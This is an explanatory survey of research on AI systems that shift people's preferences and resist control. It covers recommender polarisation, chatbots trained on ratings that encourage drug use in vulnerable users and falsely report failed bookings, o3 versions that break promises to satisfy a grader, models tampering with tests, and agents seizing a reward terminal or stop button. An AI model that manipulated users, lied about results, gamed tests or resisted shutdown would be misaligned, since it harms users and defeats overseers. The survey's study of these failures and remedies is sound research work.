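| | It cooperated last round | It defected last round |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates now | 0 | −1 |
| Defects now | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1, so a learner that always defects earns −0.5 a round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to maximise only its current reward, so they wanted it to defect. Cooperating is like changing an audience because the learner gives up reward now to be in a better position later.

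Ordinary learning algorithms defected, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and randomly alters settings such as the learning rate. The learners then often cooperated, especially in large populations. Those that happened to cooperate were in a better position when the method compared scores, so it copied them, even though none had started to plan ahead.

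Some learners cooperated even when the method compared scores after every round. Krueger and colleagues suspect that correlation is also a cause. A learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a round ago, so its good rewards tend to coincide with cooperation. To check this, they ran Q-learning alone, set to ignore future rewards. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. So designers can't assume that a system will ignore its effect on the future just because they set it to maximise immediate reward.

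Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. A learner that cooperates then helps whichever learner arrives next, so it gains no advantage when the method compares scores. In the game, swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level of ordinary algorithms, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and a comparison after every round.

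Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site. At each step the program draws a user, more often from groups loyal to the site. The recommender chooses the top article and the user clicks on something. Seeing an article always increases the interest of the user's group in its topic, and the group becomes more or less loyal depending on how much the article interests it. With population-based training, the recommender's predictions became accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. After a few hundred steps there was typically only one group left. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Among less accurate ones, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training.

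Context swapping did not work well on the news site, and the paper's main text doesn't explain why. It may be because a learner on the news site doesn't have to give up reward to change readers. In the game, a learner has to give up reward now to get more later, so it has no reason to do so once another learner gets the benefit. On the news site, showing readers the article they are most likely to click is the best choice for immediate reward, and it also strengthens their interest in the topic. A learner can therefore still change readers after context swapping removes the later reward for changing them.

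### Simulated voters

Krueger and colleagues programmed how the news site's readers would change, but the recommender did not plan ahead to change them. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether an algorithm that does plan ahead would change people's politics to get more clicks. Their recommender showed each simulated user 30 posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. Following research on how people react to opposing views on social media, they programmed users to become keener on their own side whenever they saw a post from the other side. They capped the chance of a click at 75%.

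A Q-learning recommender learned a three-stage strategy. It first inferred a left-wing user's politics by showing mostly left-wing and centrist posts. Then it showed mainly right-wing posts, which the user rarely clicked on. By the second half of the session the user had become more partisan, and the recommender showed mainly left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not polarise centrists, and it gave them what they already liked.

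For example, suppose eight right-wing posts are enough to raise the strong left user's interest in left-wing posts to the 75% cap. If the recommender shows only left-wing posts and her tastes stay the same, the expected total is 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If it starts with the eight right-wing posts and then shows 22 left-wing ones, the expected total is 8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3 clicks.

In the actual simulation, the advantage was much smaller. Kasirzadeh and Evans tried a simple rule that recommended at random for the first ten posts and then stayed with whichever source had the best click rate. It earned about as much as the Q-learning recommender. They find it worrying that the Q-learning recommender kept learning to polarise people when a safer policy would have done nearly as well. But the result suggests that a company might lose little by choosing the safer policy.

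Sparr's (2022) master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, examined what would happen if someone set out to manipulate users. Sparr trained one recommender rewarded only for clicks on far-left and far-right content, and another rewarded only for clicks on moderate content. Both were tested on 1,000 simulated users, alongside a recommender rewarded for every click, a simple rule like the one above, and random recommendations.

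| Recommender | Click rate | Users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 17% | 100% |
| Simple rule | 61% | 20% |
| Rewarded for every click | 60% | 15% |
| Rewarded for clicks on extreme content | 59% | 18% |
| Rewarded for clicks on moderate content | 51% | 23% |

The polarising recommender showed people with mild political leanings some mildly agreeable posts until they were engaged, and then switched to extreme ones. It moved most users to the two ends of the political scale, though about half of those who started in the centre left the platform. Compared with the recommender rewarded for every click, its click rate was one percentage point lower and it lost three more users in every hundred. Sparr thinks that lower click rates and higher losses of users would discourage companies from polarising people this way, but these differences are small. They were much larger when a recommender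 made users more moderate. All these results depend on rules for how users click and change their minds, which Sparr had to partly invent because real data was lacking.

### Estimating and penalising preference shifts

To avoid such effects, a company would have to predict them before launching a new recommender. It has records of what people saw and clicked on, but not of what they wanted. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained a neural network to infer preferences from such records. The network takes a user's history and gives a probability for each preference the user might have next. The method then predicts the next click from these probabilities and an assumed rule for how people choose. Training adjusts the network until these predictions fit the real clicks.

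To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers have it choose the next items for a user. They then simulate the user's click, add the items and the click to the history, and repeat. This simulates how the user's preferences would change over time under a recommender that nobody has used yet.

The company also has to decide which preference shifts (changes in what people want that follow from dealing with the system) are unwanted. Carroll and colleagues did not try to define bad shifts. Instead they chose two reference points that they considered fairly safe. One is the preferences a user started with. The other is the preferences the user would have developed if the recommendations had been random, which is a rough version of an inaction baseline, meaning what would have happened had the system done nothing. They then trained recommenders to maximise the sum of three quantities,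 with equal weights:

engagement under the user's current preferences

\+ engagement the same items would have got under the initial preferences

\+ engagement the same items would have got under the preferences formed by random recommendations

A recommender that changes people and then satisfies their new preferences scores well only on the first line.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose preferences were points on a circle, starting at around 130 degrees. Users chose less randomly near 80 and 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement from them there. Users also drifted towards preferences that they expected the recommender to satisfy. The researchers compared recommenders that maximised immediate engagement with recommenders that planned for the long term.

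| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, engagement only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-term, all three terms | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, all three terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender that maximised only engagement achieved the most engagement, by driving users into one small region of the circle. These users' eventual choices had slightly negative value by the standard of their initial preferences. The short-term recommender pushed users the same way, but less strongly, so a system can shift people's preferences even if it doesn't plan ahead.

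The recommenders trained on all three terms predictably had high totals, because they learned to maximise the total. A more informative result is that the long-term one served users' initial preferences much better, scoring 6.21 instead of −0.08. In exchange, it lost about 30% of current engagement. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company that depends on advertising might consider it significant.

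Those results assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When the researchers instead trained long-term recommenders on the network's simulated users, the one with all three terms had a true total of 15.52, against 3.36 for the one that maximised only engagement. The network's estimates also ranked the recommenders correctly, but they were too high for the most manipulative ones. The long-term, engagement-only recommender in the table had an estimated total of 8.91 and a true total of 6.33. A company that relied on such estimates might approve a harmful system because it looked only somewhat worse than the alternatives. Carroll and colleagues also say that they chose a setting in which a long-term recommender would gain by shifting preferences, and that not every real setting is like that.

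### Experiments on real feeds

The simulations show that a recommender can gain by shifting people if they respond as the programmers assumed. To find out whether recommenders on real platforms do shift people, we need experiments that change the feeds of randomly chosen users and compare those users with everyone else.

Bocconi University describes an early study, conducted with Meta during the 2020 US election, in which turning off Facebook's algorithm had no measurable effect on users' political attitudes.

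*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) found that the order of posts can affect how people feel about their political opponents. The ten-day experiment involved 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. It moved those posts up the feed for some people and down for others, without removing any. According to Northeastern University, people who saw more of these posts became about 2 points cooler towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw fewer became about 2 points warmer. The change is small, but it came from only ten days of reordering. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, says that users could not notice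 the reranking.

The researchers wrote the ranking rule themselves, so this experiment shows the effects a ranking can have but doesn't measure those of X's own algorithm. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested that algorithm in 2023 (*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, 2026). They randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active US users to spend seven weeks with either the algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of the accounts they followed.

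People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more, and some of their opinions became more conservative. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to regard the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable. Their views on the war in Ukraine also moved towards the Kremlin's. But the switch did not detectably change which party they supported or how they felt about the other side.

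Switching from the algorithmic feed had no comparable effect on people's opinions. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this is because the algorithm shows people more posts by conservative activists, and people start following some of those accounts and still see their posts after the algorithm is off.

This may help explain the Facebook result, since that study also turned an algorithm off for people who had already been using it. Comparing those people with people who keep the algorithm measures the effect of removing it, which may be much smaller than the effect it has already had. The same problem affects any attempt to measure an inaction baseline on people who have used a system for years. Facebook and X also differ in other ways, so the two studies may disagree for reasons unrelated to whether the algorithm was turned on or off.

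None of these experiments shows that shifting opinions raises the score a platform's algorithm is trying to maximize. An instrumental control incentive requires a path from the ranking through people's opinions to that score. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranking affected both opinions and engagement, but the change in opinions need not have caused the extra engagement. Activist posts may hold people's attention whether or not they persuade anyone, in which case the political shift was a side effect.

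Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest telling the difference by asking whether an algorithm learned to recommend differently than it would have in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. If it did, they say it "exploits" user tampering. Researchers can simulate that world, but nobody can train a recommender on real people whose preferences never respond to it. So the field evidence supports the claim that feeds can change some political views, but the claim that algorithms do this because it increases their reward still depends mainly on simulations and causal reasoning.

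### Chatbots trained on approval

A chatbot can influence people more directly than a feed can, because it writes its own messages and can tailor them to one person. Companies have a reason to train chatbots on users' ratings, such as thumbs up and thumbs down, because users supply them for free. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied how such training might affect small language models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

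Other language models played the users and rated the replies. In each round of training, the chatbot talked with these simulated users, and the researchers trained it to produce more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones. There were four kinds of conversation:

- Users in a therapy-like chat described a harmful desire, such as taking drugs, and rated the chatbot well if it encouraged them.
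- Users asked the chatbot to book something, but the booking tool always failed, and they could not see the error.
- Users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and their later ratings depended on what they did.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their own opinions.

The chatbot behaved well at first in nearly all of these. Within a few rounds, it encouraged drug use and violence, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of harmful choices, and agreed with extreme political views. Larger models, up to Gemma-2 with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

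In the therapy-like chats, the conversation ended after one reply, so the chatbot was rewarded for predicting what each user wanted to hear but not for influencing what the user did next. In the advice conversations, users who chose the harmful act had a good experience and gave better ratings afterwards. The chatbot was therefore rewarded for steering users towards that act, and it learned to make the harmful choice much more likely. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic, because harmful choices don't always turn out well.

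It is also unrealistic that every user would reward harmful encouragement, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. As few as 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, and the rest rated bad advice badly. Each conversation began with some background on the user, which suggested that the vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the vulnerable users and give everyone else sensible advice. It still did so when the background used other cues and did not suggest that anyone was gullible.

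A small example shows why 2% can be enough. Suppose the average ratings are these:

| | Ordinary users (98%) | Vulnerable users (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible advice | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Harmful encouragement | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A chatbot that gives everyone sensible advice gets an average rating of 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.79. One that encourages everyone gets 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.116. If the chatbot has to treat everyone alike, the ordinary users' ratings protect the vulnerable users. But if it can tell them apart, it can give the ordinary users sensible advice and encourage the vulnerable ones, which gets 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802. The gain is small, but it doesn't lower any ordinary user's rating.

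Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed ordinary safety training into each round, but this made little difference to the therapy chats even when it supplied 75% of the training data. They also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions worked best everywhere. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. This behaviour is harder for a judge to recognise as harmful, and it influences people's choices instead of deceiving them about a result.

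Standard tests missed most of this behaviour. On existing benchmarks for flattery and toxic language, the harmful chatbots often scored about the same as the original model. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, there was no difference in scores. Safety training improved the scores of chatbots that were still harmful in therapy chats. A general test is unlikely to include the cues that trigger the behaviour.

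These results depend on simulated people whose background reveals how easy they are to influence. Williams and colleagues reply that the problem could arise even if only a small minority of real users rewarded bad advice, but the chatbot would also need some way to recognise those users, such as a memory of past conversations. A chatbot usually has no information about the paid workers who rate its answers, so it can't target them individually, but it can still learn tricks that work on most of them. Wen and colleagues found evidence of this in a 2024 study with real people, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the raters about whether the models' answers to factual and programming questions were correct.

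### A test for supporting people's agency

A chatbot that manipulates people might still pass tests for flattery and toxic language. *HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests directly whether chatbots leave people in charge of their own decisions. It defines human agency as a person's capacity to deliberately shape their future by acting in their environment, and it scores chatbots on six kinds of behaviour that its authors think support this capacity. A language model wrote 500 test messages for each kind, and another model, o3, graded the replies by subtracting points for specified faults. The averages below are for 20 chatbots, most of which have since been replaced by newer ones.

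| Behaviour | What the user does in the test | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | States an unusual value and asks for help with a decision | 41.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the chatbot to make a major life decision | 38.7% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 37.2% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes a false statement in a longer message | 30.7% |
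| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 30.5% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out information the chatbot needs | 12.8% |

The results varied widely, even within one company. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.8% on deferring important decisions, while its GPT-4.1 scored 3.5%. A typical chatbot expressed some hesitation and then told the user what to do. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 23.3%, compared with 56.2% for Meta's.

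Anthropic's models could have got that low score without tricking anyone. In these tests, a user might have to choose between something odd they care about, such as picking numbers that read the same backwards, and a conventional benefit such as money. A chatbot lost points if it steered the user towards the money. Some people would call that good advice, so the score depends on a disputed view of when influence is wrong. The other categories raise similar doubts. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge, for instance, that an experienced user may want a quick answer rather than a clarifying question.

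They also had 468 people grade some of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, o3's agreement with the average human grade was 0.58, while an individual person's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. The automatic grader is therefore a fair guide to average opinion, but people differ widely about what supports agency. The test also uses only a single reply to an invented user, so it can't show whether real users would have decided differently or whether a chatbot would change its advice after learning more about them.

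### Models that learn what the grader wants

Another weakness of any test of this sort is that a model may behave well because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes a grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a model that does what its developers intend will behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

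The researchers made them disagree. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers one style of computer code and that users prefer another. The other copy learned the reverse. If the code follows the grader's supposed preference in both copies, the model is putting the grader first. The measure is the difference between two rates:

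(how often the model uses style A if the grader prefers A and users prefer B) − (how often it uses A if the grader prefers B and users prefer A)

For most of their results, Højmark and colleagues converted the rates to log-odds to compare styles that models use very often with styles they rarely use. They checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the user or the developer. It identified the right target in most cases, but it did poorly with the model trained to please users, which still leaned towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

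They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that aimed only to improve its abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions were more likely to follow the grader over the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When the grader was not involved, their choices among the other three changed much less, so it is unlikely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing the documents.

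The same thing happened with honesty. In one task, a model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, then finds it needs the tool to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents said OpenAI's leadership had the opposite preference. The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task, so the documents did not make it dishonest. It became honest when it learned that the grader would reward honesty, even though it had also learned that its developers wanted the task done at all costs.

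Training that rewards cheating can have a similar effect. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained two models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on programming tasks in a way that led them to tamper with the tests of their code. On short coding tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points in the trained version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points after the training, compared with 2 in the original.

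Højmark and colleagues' evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model family, o3. They tested the models mostly on short tasks and did not test the version of o3 that the public used. But newer models also show signs of this tendency. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

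The graders in these experiments are automatic. The models predict what the graders will reward and fit their behaviour to it, as Ana's agent fitted its reservations to her luggage. They don't try to change what the graders reward. The danger to users is indirect. A model that has learned to do this might respect people's choices throughout a test like HumanAgencyBench because it predicts that the grader will reward that, and then treat people differently when the reward depends on their approval.

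## Removing the agent's reason to steer

Tests can't establish whether an agent will steer people if it may behave well only when it expects to be graded. Designers can instead change what the agent is rewarded for. Everitt and colleagues did this for the click-maximising recommender by rewarding it for the clicks it would get if a user's opinions had not changed. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalises this method. The agent still forecasts what people will choose, but its score leaves out anything it would gain by changing those choices.

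### Delicate states

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world delicate if it is both subtle (hard to write a reward for) and manipulable (deliberate influence on it can easily do harm). A person's political beliefs are an example. Few people would trust a company to list the beliefs its users ought to have, and a system that set out to change users' political beliefs could do a lot of damage.

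A state can be subtle for several reasons. Its values may have no defensible ranking, or designers may be unable to describe the ranking they have in mind. The law may forbid deliberately influencing it, as when a trader tries to move the price of an asset. A reward may also be unenforceable. If the state is the program that computes the agent's reward, an agent that alters it can also delete the penalty for doing so.

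Leaving a delicate state out of the reward doesn't protect it. The recommender's reward counted only clicks, but opinions affect clicks, so the recommender still had a reason to change opinions. Removing that reason makes the agent safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that actions aimed at something else are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily for someone who presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet.

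They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and others push them in many directions. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's feed changed some users' opinions, which counts against this whether or not the change served the algorithm's objective. One bad side effect shows that a state is unstable, but nobody has a general way to prove stability.

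### Scoring an action as if the choice had stayed the same

Let Z be the delicate variable. The method has three steps:

1. Choose a default action, written ā, such as doing nothing.
2. Work out the value Z would have taken under the default action, written Z_ā.
3. Score each possible action a by the utility it would produce if it had all its usual effects except that Z took the value Z_ā.

An ordinary planner maximises E[U(a, Z_a)], where Z responds to the action it is considering. The new agent maximises

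E[U(a, Z_ā)]

This is the general form of a path-specific objective. Z_ā depends on the default action ā and not on a, so the agent optimises its score in a model with no directed path from a through Z to that score. Everitt and colleagues' theorem implies that the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z. If the agent acts repeatedly, the designers must also assume a policy for its later actions and replace the whole future course of Z in the same way.

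For Ana, let Z be her journey and let the default be to send no message. She then takes the train 10% of the time when she has luggage and 60% of the time when she doesn't, whatever the agent is considering. The agent's options have these scores:

| | Ana has luggage | Ana has no luggage |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve | 1 | 6 |
| Do not reserve | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Send the message and reserve | 0 | 5 |
| Send the message, do not reserve | 4.4 | 1.4 |

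Sending the message now only subtracts 1 from what the agent earns, so the agent never sends it. It reserves when Ana has no luggage, and its average goes back to 5.76, which is 2.24 less than it could earn by sending the message every day. The agent still benefits from predicting Ana's choices well, but better predictions no longer make sending the message more attractive.

The result depends on the default. If the designers had made sending the message the default, the agent would assume that Ana takes the train 90% of the time whatever it does. It would give reserving a score of 9 without the message and 8 with it, so it would reserve every day and send nothing. But Ana would then take the train on only 40% of days, and the agent would earn 4.

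Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to obtain the substitute value. The most principled is to simulate what would happen under a trusted policy. Designers who can't do that can use a rule for how the state usually develops, or freeze the state at its present value. The choice of method determines which influences count as normal. If Ana's travel app has sent parking warnings for years, the designers must decide whether her undisturbed choice is the one she makes with the warnings or without them. Sun and colleagues' courteous car raised the same problem, since its baseline determined who had the right of way. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what is delicate is a complicated ethical decision, and the same is true of choosing the substitute value.

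### The ice cream and the news site

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into a river. The delicate state is the person's position, and its substitute value is where the person is now.

| Agent | What it does | Average reward | Average reward if barging cost 11 |
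|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Usually takes the long path, but adapts | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The last agent occasionally barges by accident. Its next decision starts from the person's real position, so it then takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues think this is often what we want, because the agent responds to changes without having planned them. It would also walk past a person in a river, since its score gives it no reason to help. Designers could penalise barging in a case this simple, but the method is meant for states where nobody can write such a penalty.

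They also tested it on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where readers become more interested in whatever they see. They treated readers' interests as delicate, but not readers' loyalty, because a site may fairly earn loyalty by serving people well. In population-based training, they scored the recommenders using three substitutes for readers' actual interests: the interests readers started with, the interests they would have had after random recommendations, and interests generated by a rule that made each reader's favourite topic slightly more popular at every step.

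The simulation had ten types of reader and ten types of article, and the researchers ran it 100 times for 2,000 steps. All three substitutes slowed the drift in interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. Random recommendations worked slightly better than the others. Loyalty changed about as much as before, which the researchers intended.

Readers' interests still drifted. Even a completely random recommender changed them somewhat, and an accurate one changes them faster. This site is not stable, so removing the incentive could not make it safe. The experiment also helps explain why Krueger and colleagues' context swapping had worked poorly there. Swapping reduced the drift at first by slowing learning, but eventually increased it by making the recommenders more accurate.

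### Planning in an edited world

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent with two models. The "learning world" represents the agent's real interactions, which it uses to learn to predict what will happen. The "planning world" starts as a copy of those predictions, and the designers then edit it by removing or rerouting arrows in its causal diagram. The agent finds the best action in the planning world and takes it in the real world. At the next step, it builds a new planning world from its latest observations.

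Removing an agent's reason to steer people can make it indifferent to their decisions to change its goal. In Holtman's example, an agent's owners can type a new reward function into a terminal. The current function gives one point per paperclip. In one time step, the agent can either make 10 paperclips or type in a function that gives 10^10,000 points per step. If it plans with an accurate model, it will take over the terminal. The gain is so large that it would fight its owners for the terminal even with a 1% chance of winning.

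In the edited planning world, the reward function in force now scores every future step, whatever anyone types later. The agent would therefore lose 10 paperclips by using the terminal and gain nothing. It also has no direct reason to stop its owners from using the terminal. When they do, the next planning world starts from the new function, and the agent pursues it.

Holtman calls an agent indifferent to a variable in its planning world if its expected utility there would be the same whatever values or probabilities the designers gave that variable. The same design works for a stop button, which has no effect in the planning world but stops the agent in the real one. The agent pursues its goal only in the planning world, where pressing the button changes nothing. Holtman argues that anyone who expects a clever enough agent to see the button as a threat to its goal and disable it is confusing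 the two worlds.

The agent may still have indirect reasons to interfere. It is indifferent to the terminal's signal, but it could still use the terminal's metal to make paperclips. Holtman suggests keeping the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent an easier source of scrap. A harder case is an agent that plans to threaten people until they help it make paperclips. It may predict that threats will work better if it first blocks access to the stop button. Holtman therefore recommends several independent safety mechanisms and doesn't expect any design to reduce the risk to zero.

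### Comparisons that nobody can observe

The designers can calculate Ana's path-specific score just by watching her on days without a message. Over several steps, however, experiments usually can't determine the score. Suppose an article persuades a reader to stay on a news site. Staying leads to more clicks and gives the site more time to change the reader's interests, which leads to further clicks. The designers want to count the first effect but not the second. To measure it, they would need a reader who stayed because of the actual article but whose interests developed as if the site had shown the default one.

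Farquhar and colleagues point out that this problem arises whenever the action affects something that influences the score through both a path that counts and one that doesn't. A simulation can calculate the missing comparison, but designers need further assumptions to calculate it for real people. Carey adds that designers must know either how the agent expects to change people or how people's preferences would develop naturally.

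*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) shows how an agent can learn the wrong answer from accurate data. For example, a mobile game chooses opponents for new players and earns money when they buy weapons. It can match a new player with a strong opponent who carries an expensive mace, so that the new player loses and wants one too. To prevent this, the designers tell the system to predict purchases as if the player's ranking of weapons had not changed.

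Suppose the mace is no better than a cheaper sword. Players who lose to a mace come to rate maces more highly and also learn how to use one. These changes always occur together in the data, so the system can't determine which one leads to the purchase. If it attributes the purchase to the new skill, holding the ranking fixed makes no difference, and it will keep choosing opponents with maces. More data might include a few players who learned the skill without changing their ranking, but they may be unusual. One might be an artist who buys the mace for its looks, and the system would then base its treatment of everyone on the artist. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* similarly warns that an incentive to control one variable can produce the same decisions as an incentive to control another.

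In the discussion below the essay, the researchers who introduced the incentive concept agreed that an agent with no incentive to control something may still influence it as a side effect. They said they now used the term "instrumental control incentive" to make that clear. Armstrong answered that the problem was more dangerous than a side effect, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the player on purpose.

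Holtman proposed in the same discussion that the designers also hold the player's skill fixed. Each additional variable they hold fixed removes another way for the system to manipulate players but also makes it worse at selling weapons, and if they fixed enough variables, they might as well choose opponents at random.

Holtman also gave a case in which the original method helps. A site suggests five posts in a row, and readers leave the first time they don't click. They have a 50% chance of clicking each cat post. They have only a 40% chance of clicking a first panda post, but reading it makes them click every later panda post. Five cat posts get 0.97 clicks on average, and five panda posts get 2. An agent that ignores the change in readers' tastes expects only 0.66 clicks from the panda posts, so it shows cats. If every available post changed people's opinions, no rule for choosing among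 them could prevent some influence.

### When people do respond

An agent that plans with a deliberately false model can be badly wrong about people. Suppose an advertiser pays Ana's agent 3 for every parking message. The message now brings a profit of 2 after its cost, so the path-specific agent sends it every day. On luggage days, the agent still assumes that she will probably drive, so it doesn't reserve a seat and expects to score 5.4 + 2 = 7.4. But after getting the message, Ana takes the train 90% of the time. The agent has unintentionally steered her onto a train where she has no seat, and it scores 0.1 × 6 + 2 = 2.6 on average.

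The agent would do better if it decided about the seat after Ana had read the message. Its new forecast could then start from what had happened, as it did after the accidental barging. This would get Ana a seat, but it would not stop the agent from sending the message.

The people in Holtman's planning world have no working terminal, so they can't correct the agent by changing its goal. In a simulation Holtman describes, they physically attack it instead. An agent could therefore prepare for an attack that real people have no reason to make, because their terminal works.

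*Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor, 2016) proposed an early version of the substitution, in which the default is the agent's own usual behaviour. A commenter applied it to a game much like matching pennies. The agent gets 1 if the two coins differ, but the opponent sees the agent's coin first and always matches it. The agent randomises and expects 0.5 a round, but always gets 0.

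Another commenter showed that such an agent can ignore useful evidence. Suppose people will press a button if a coin lands heads. A paperclip is worth 3 if they press it, and a staple is worth 2 if they don't. An agent that sees the coin should make a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails, for an average of 2.5. Taylor's rule draws the substitute button press without regard to the coin, so the agent always makes paperclips and averages 1.5. By the same reasoning, an agent would ignore signs that people were about to switch it off. One reply was that the designers had asked for this, but the commenter answered that the designers should also want the agent to react to such signs without trying to influence the button. Farquhar and colleagues' version can react to the coin in this way, because it forecasts the default outcome from the current state, which includes the coin.

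### Shutdown games

In Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, the human choice is whether to switch the agent off. Carey's thesis calls these models "shutdown games". In the main example, a user is equally likely to value or dislike talking to a chatbot. Continuing is worth 1 to a user who values it and −1 to one who doesn't, and stopping is worth 0. The chatbot can manipulate the user into making the opposite request from the one they would have made. It can then obey the request or do the reverse. The user's expected utility is:

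| | Obeys | Does the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Does not manipulate | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Manipulates | −0.5 | 0.5 |

A chatbot that manipulates and then disobeys gives this user the right outcome. But if the user came to care only about being obeyed, it would fail them completely. Carey and Everitt prove that the overseer can expect to be no worse off than a chosen neutral level, here 0, if three conditions hold:

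- The agent is obedient. It shuts down whenever the overseer asks, along with any other agents it has created.
- The overseer is vigilant. They ask for shutdown whenever, on the information they have, they should expect continuing to be worse than stopping.
- The agent is cautious. Shutting it down would leave the overseer with an expected utility of at least 0.

Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant overseer asks the agent to stop and an obedient agent does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good. The overseer therefore does at least as well as if the agent always shut down, and caution ensures that shutting down is worth at least 0. Without caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

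These conditions don't rule out all manipulation. An agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant overseer would let it continue because the overall result was good.

A path-specific objective called causal indifference goes some way towards meeting the conditions. The agent chooses the policy that maximises

E[R_N | do(continue)] + E[R_S | do(stop)]

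R_N is the agent's normal reward, and R_S rewards the agent for shutting down. Because the formula sets the overseer's request by intervention, the agent gains nothing by influencing that request. It does benefit from being ready for either request, so it avoids creating helpers that nobody can switch off.

The agent has no reason to keep the overseer well informed, however, and may still manipulate them. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, manipulating the overseer earns the agent some reward apart from any effect on the shutdown request. The agent therefore manipulates the overseer, who sometimes fails to ask for shutdown when they should, and the overseer's expected utility falls to −1/4. In Farquhar and colleagues' terms, the overseer's request is not stable.

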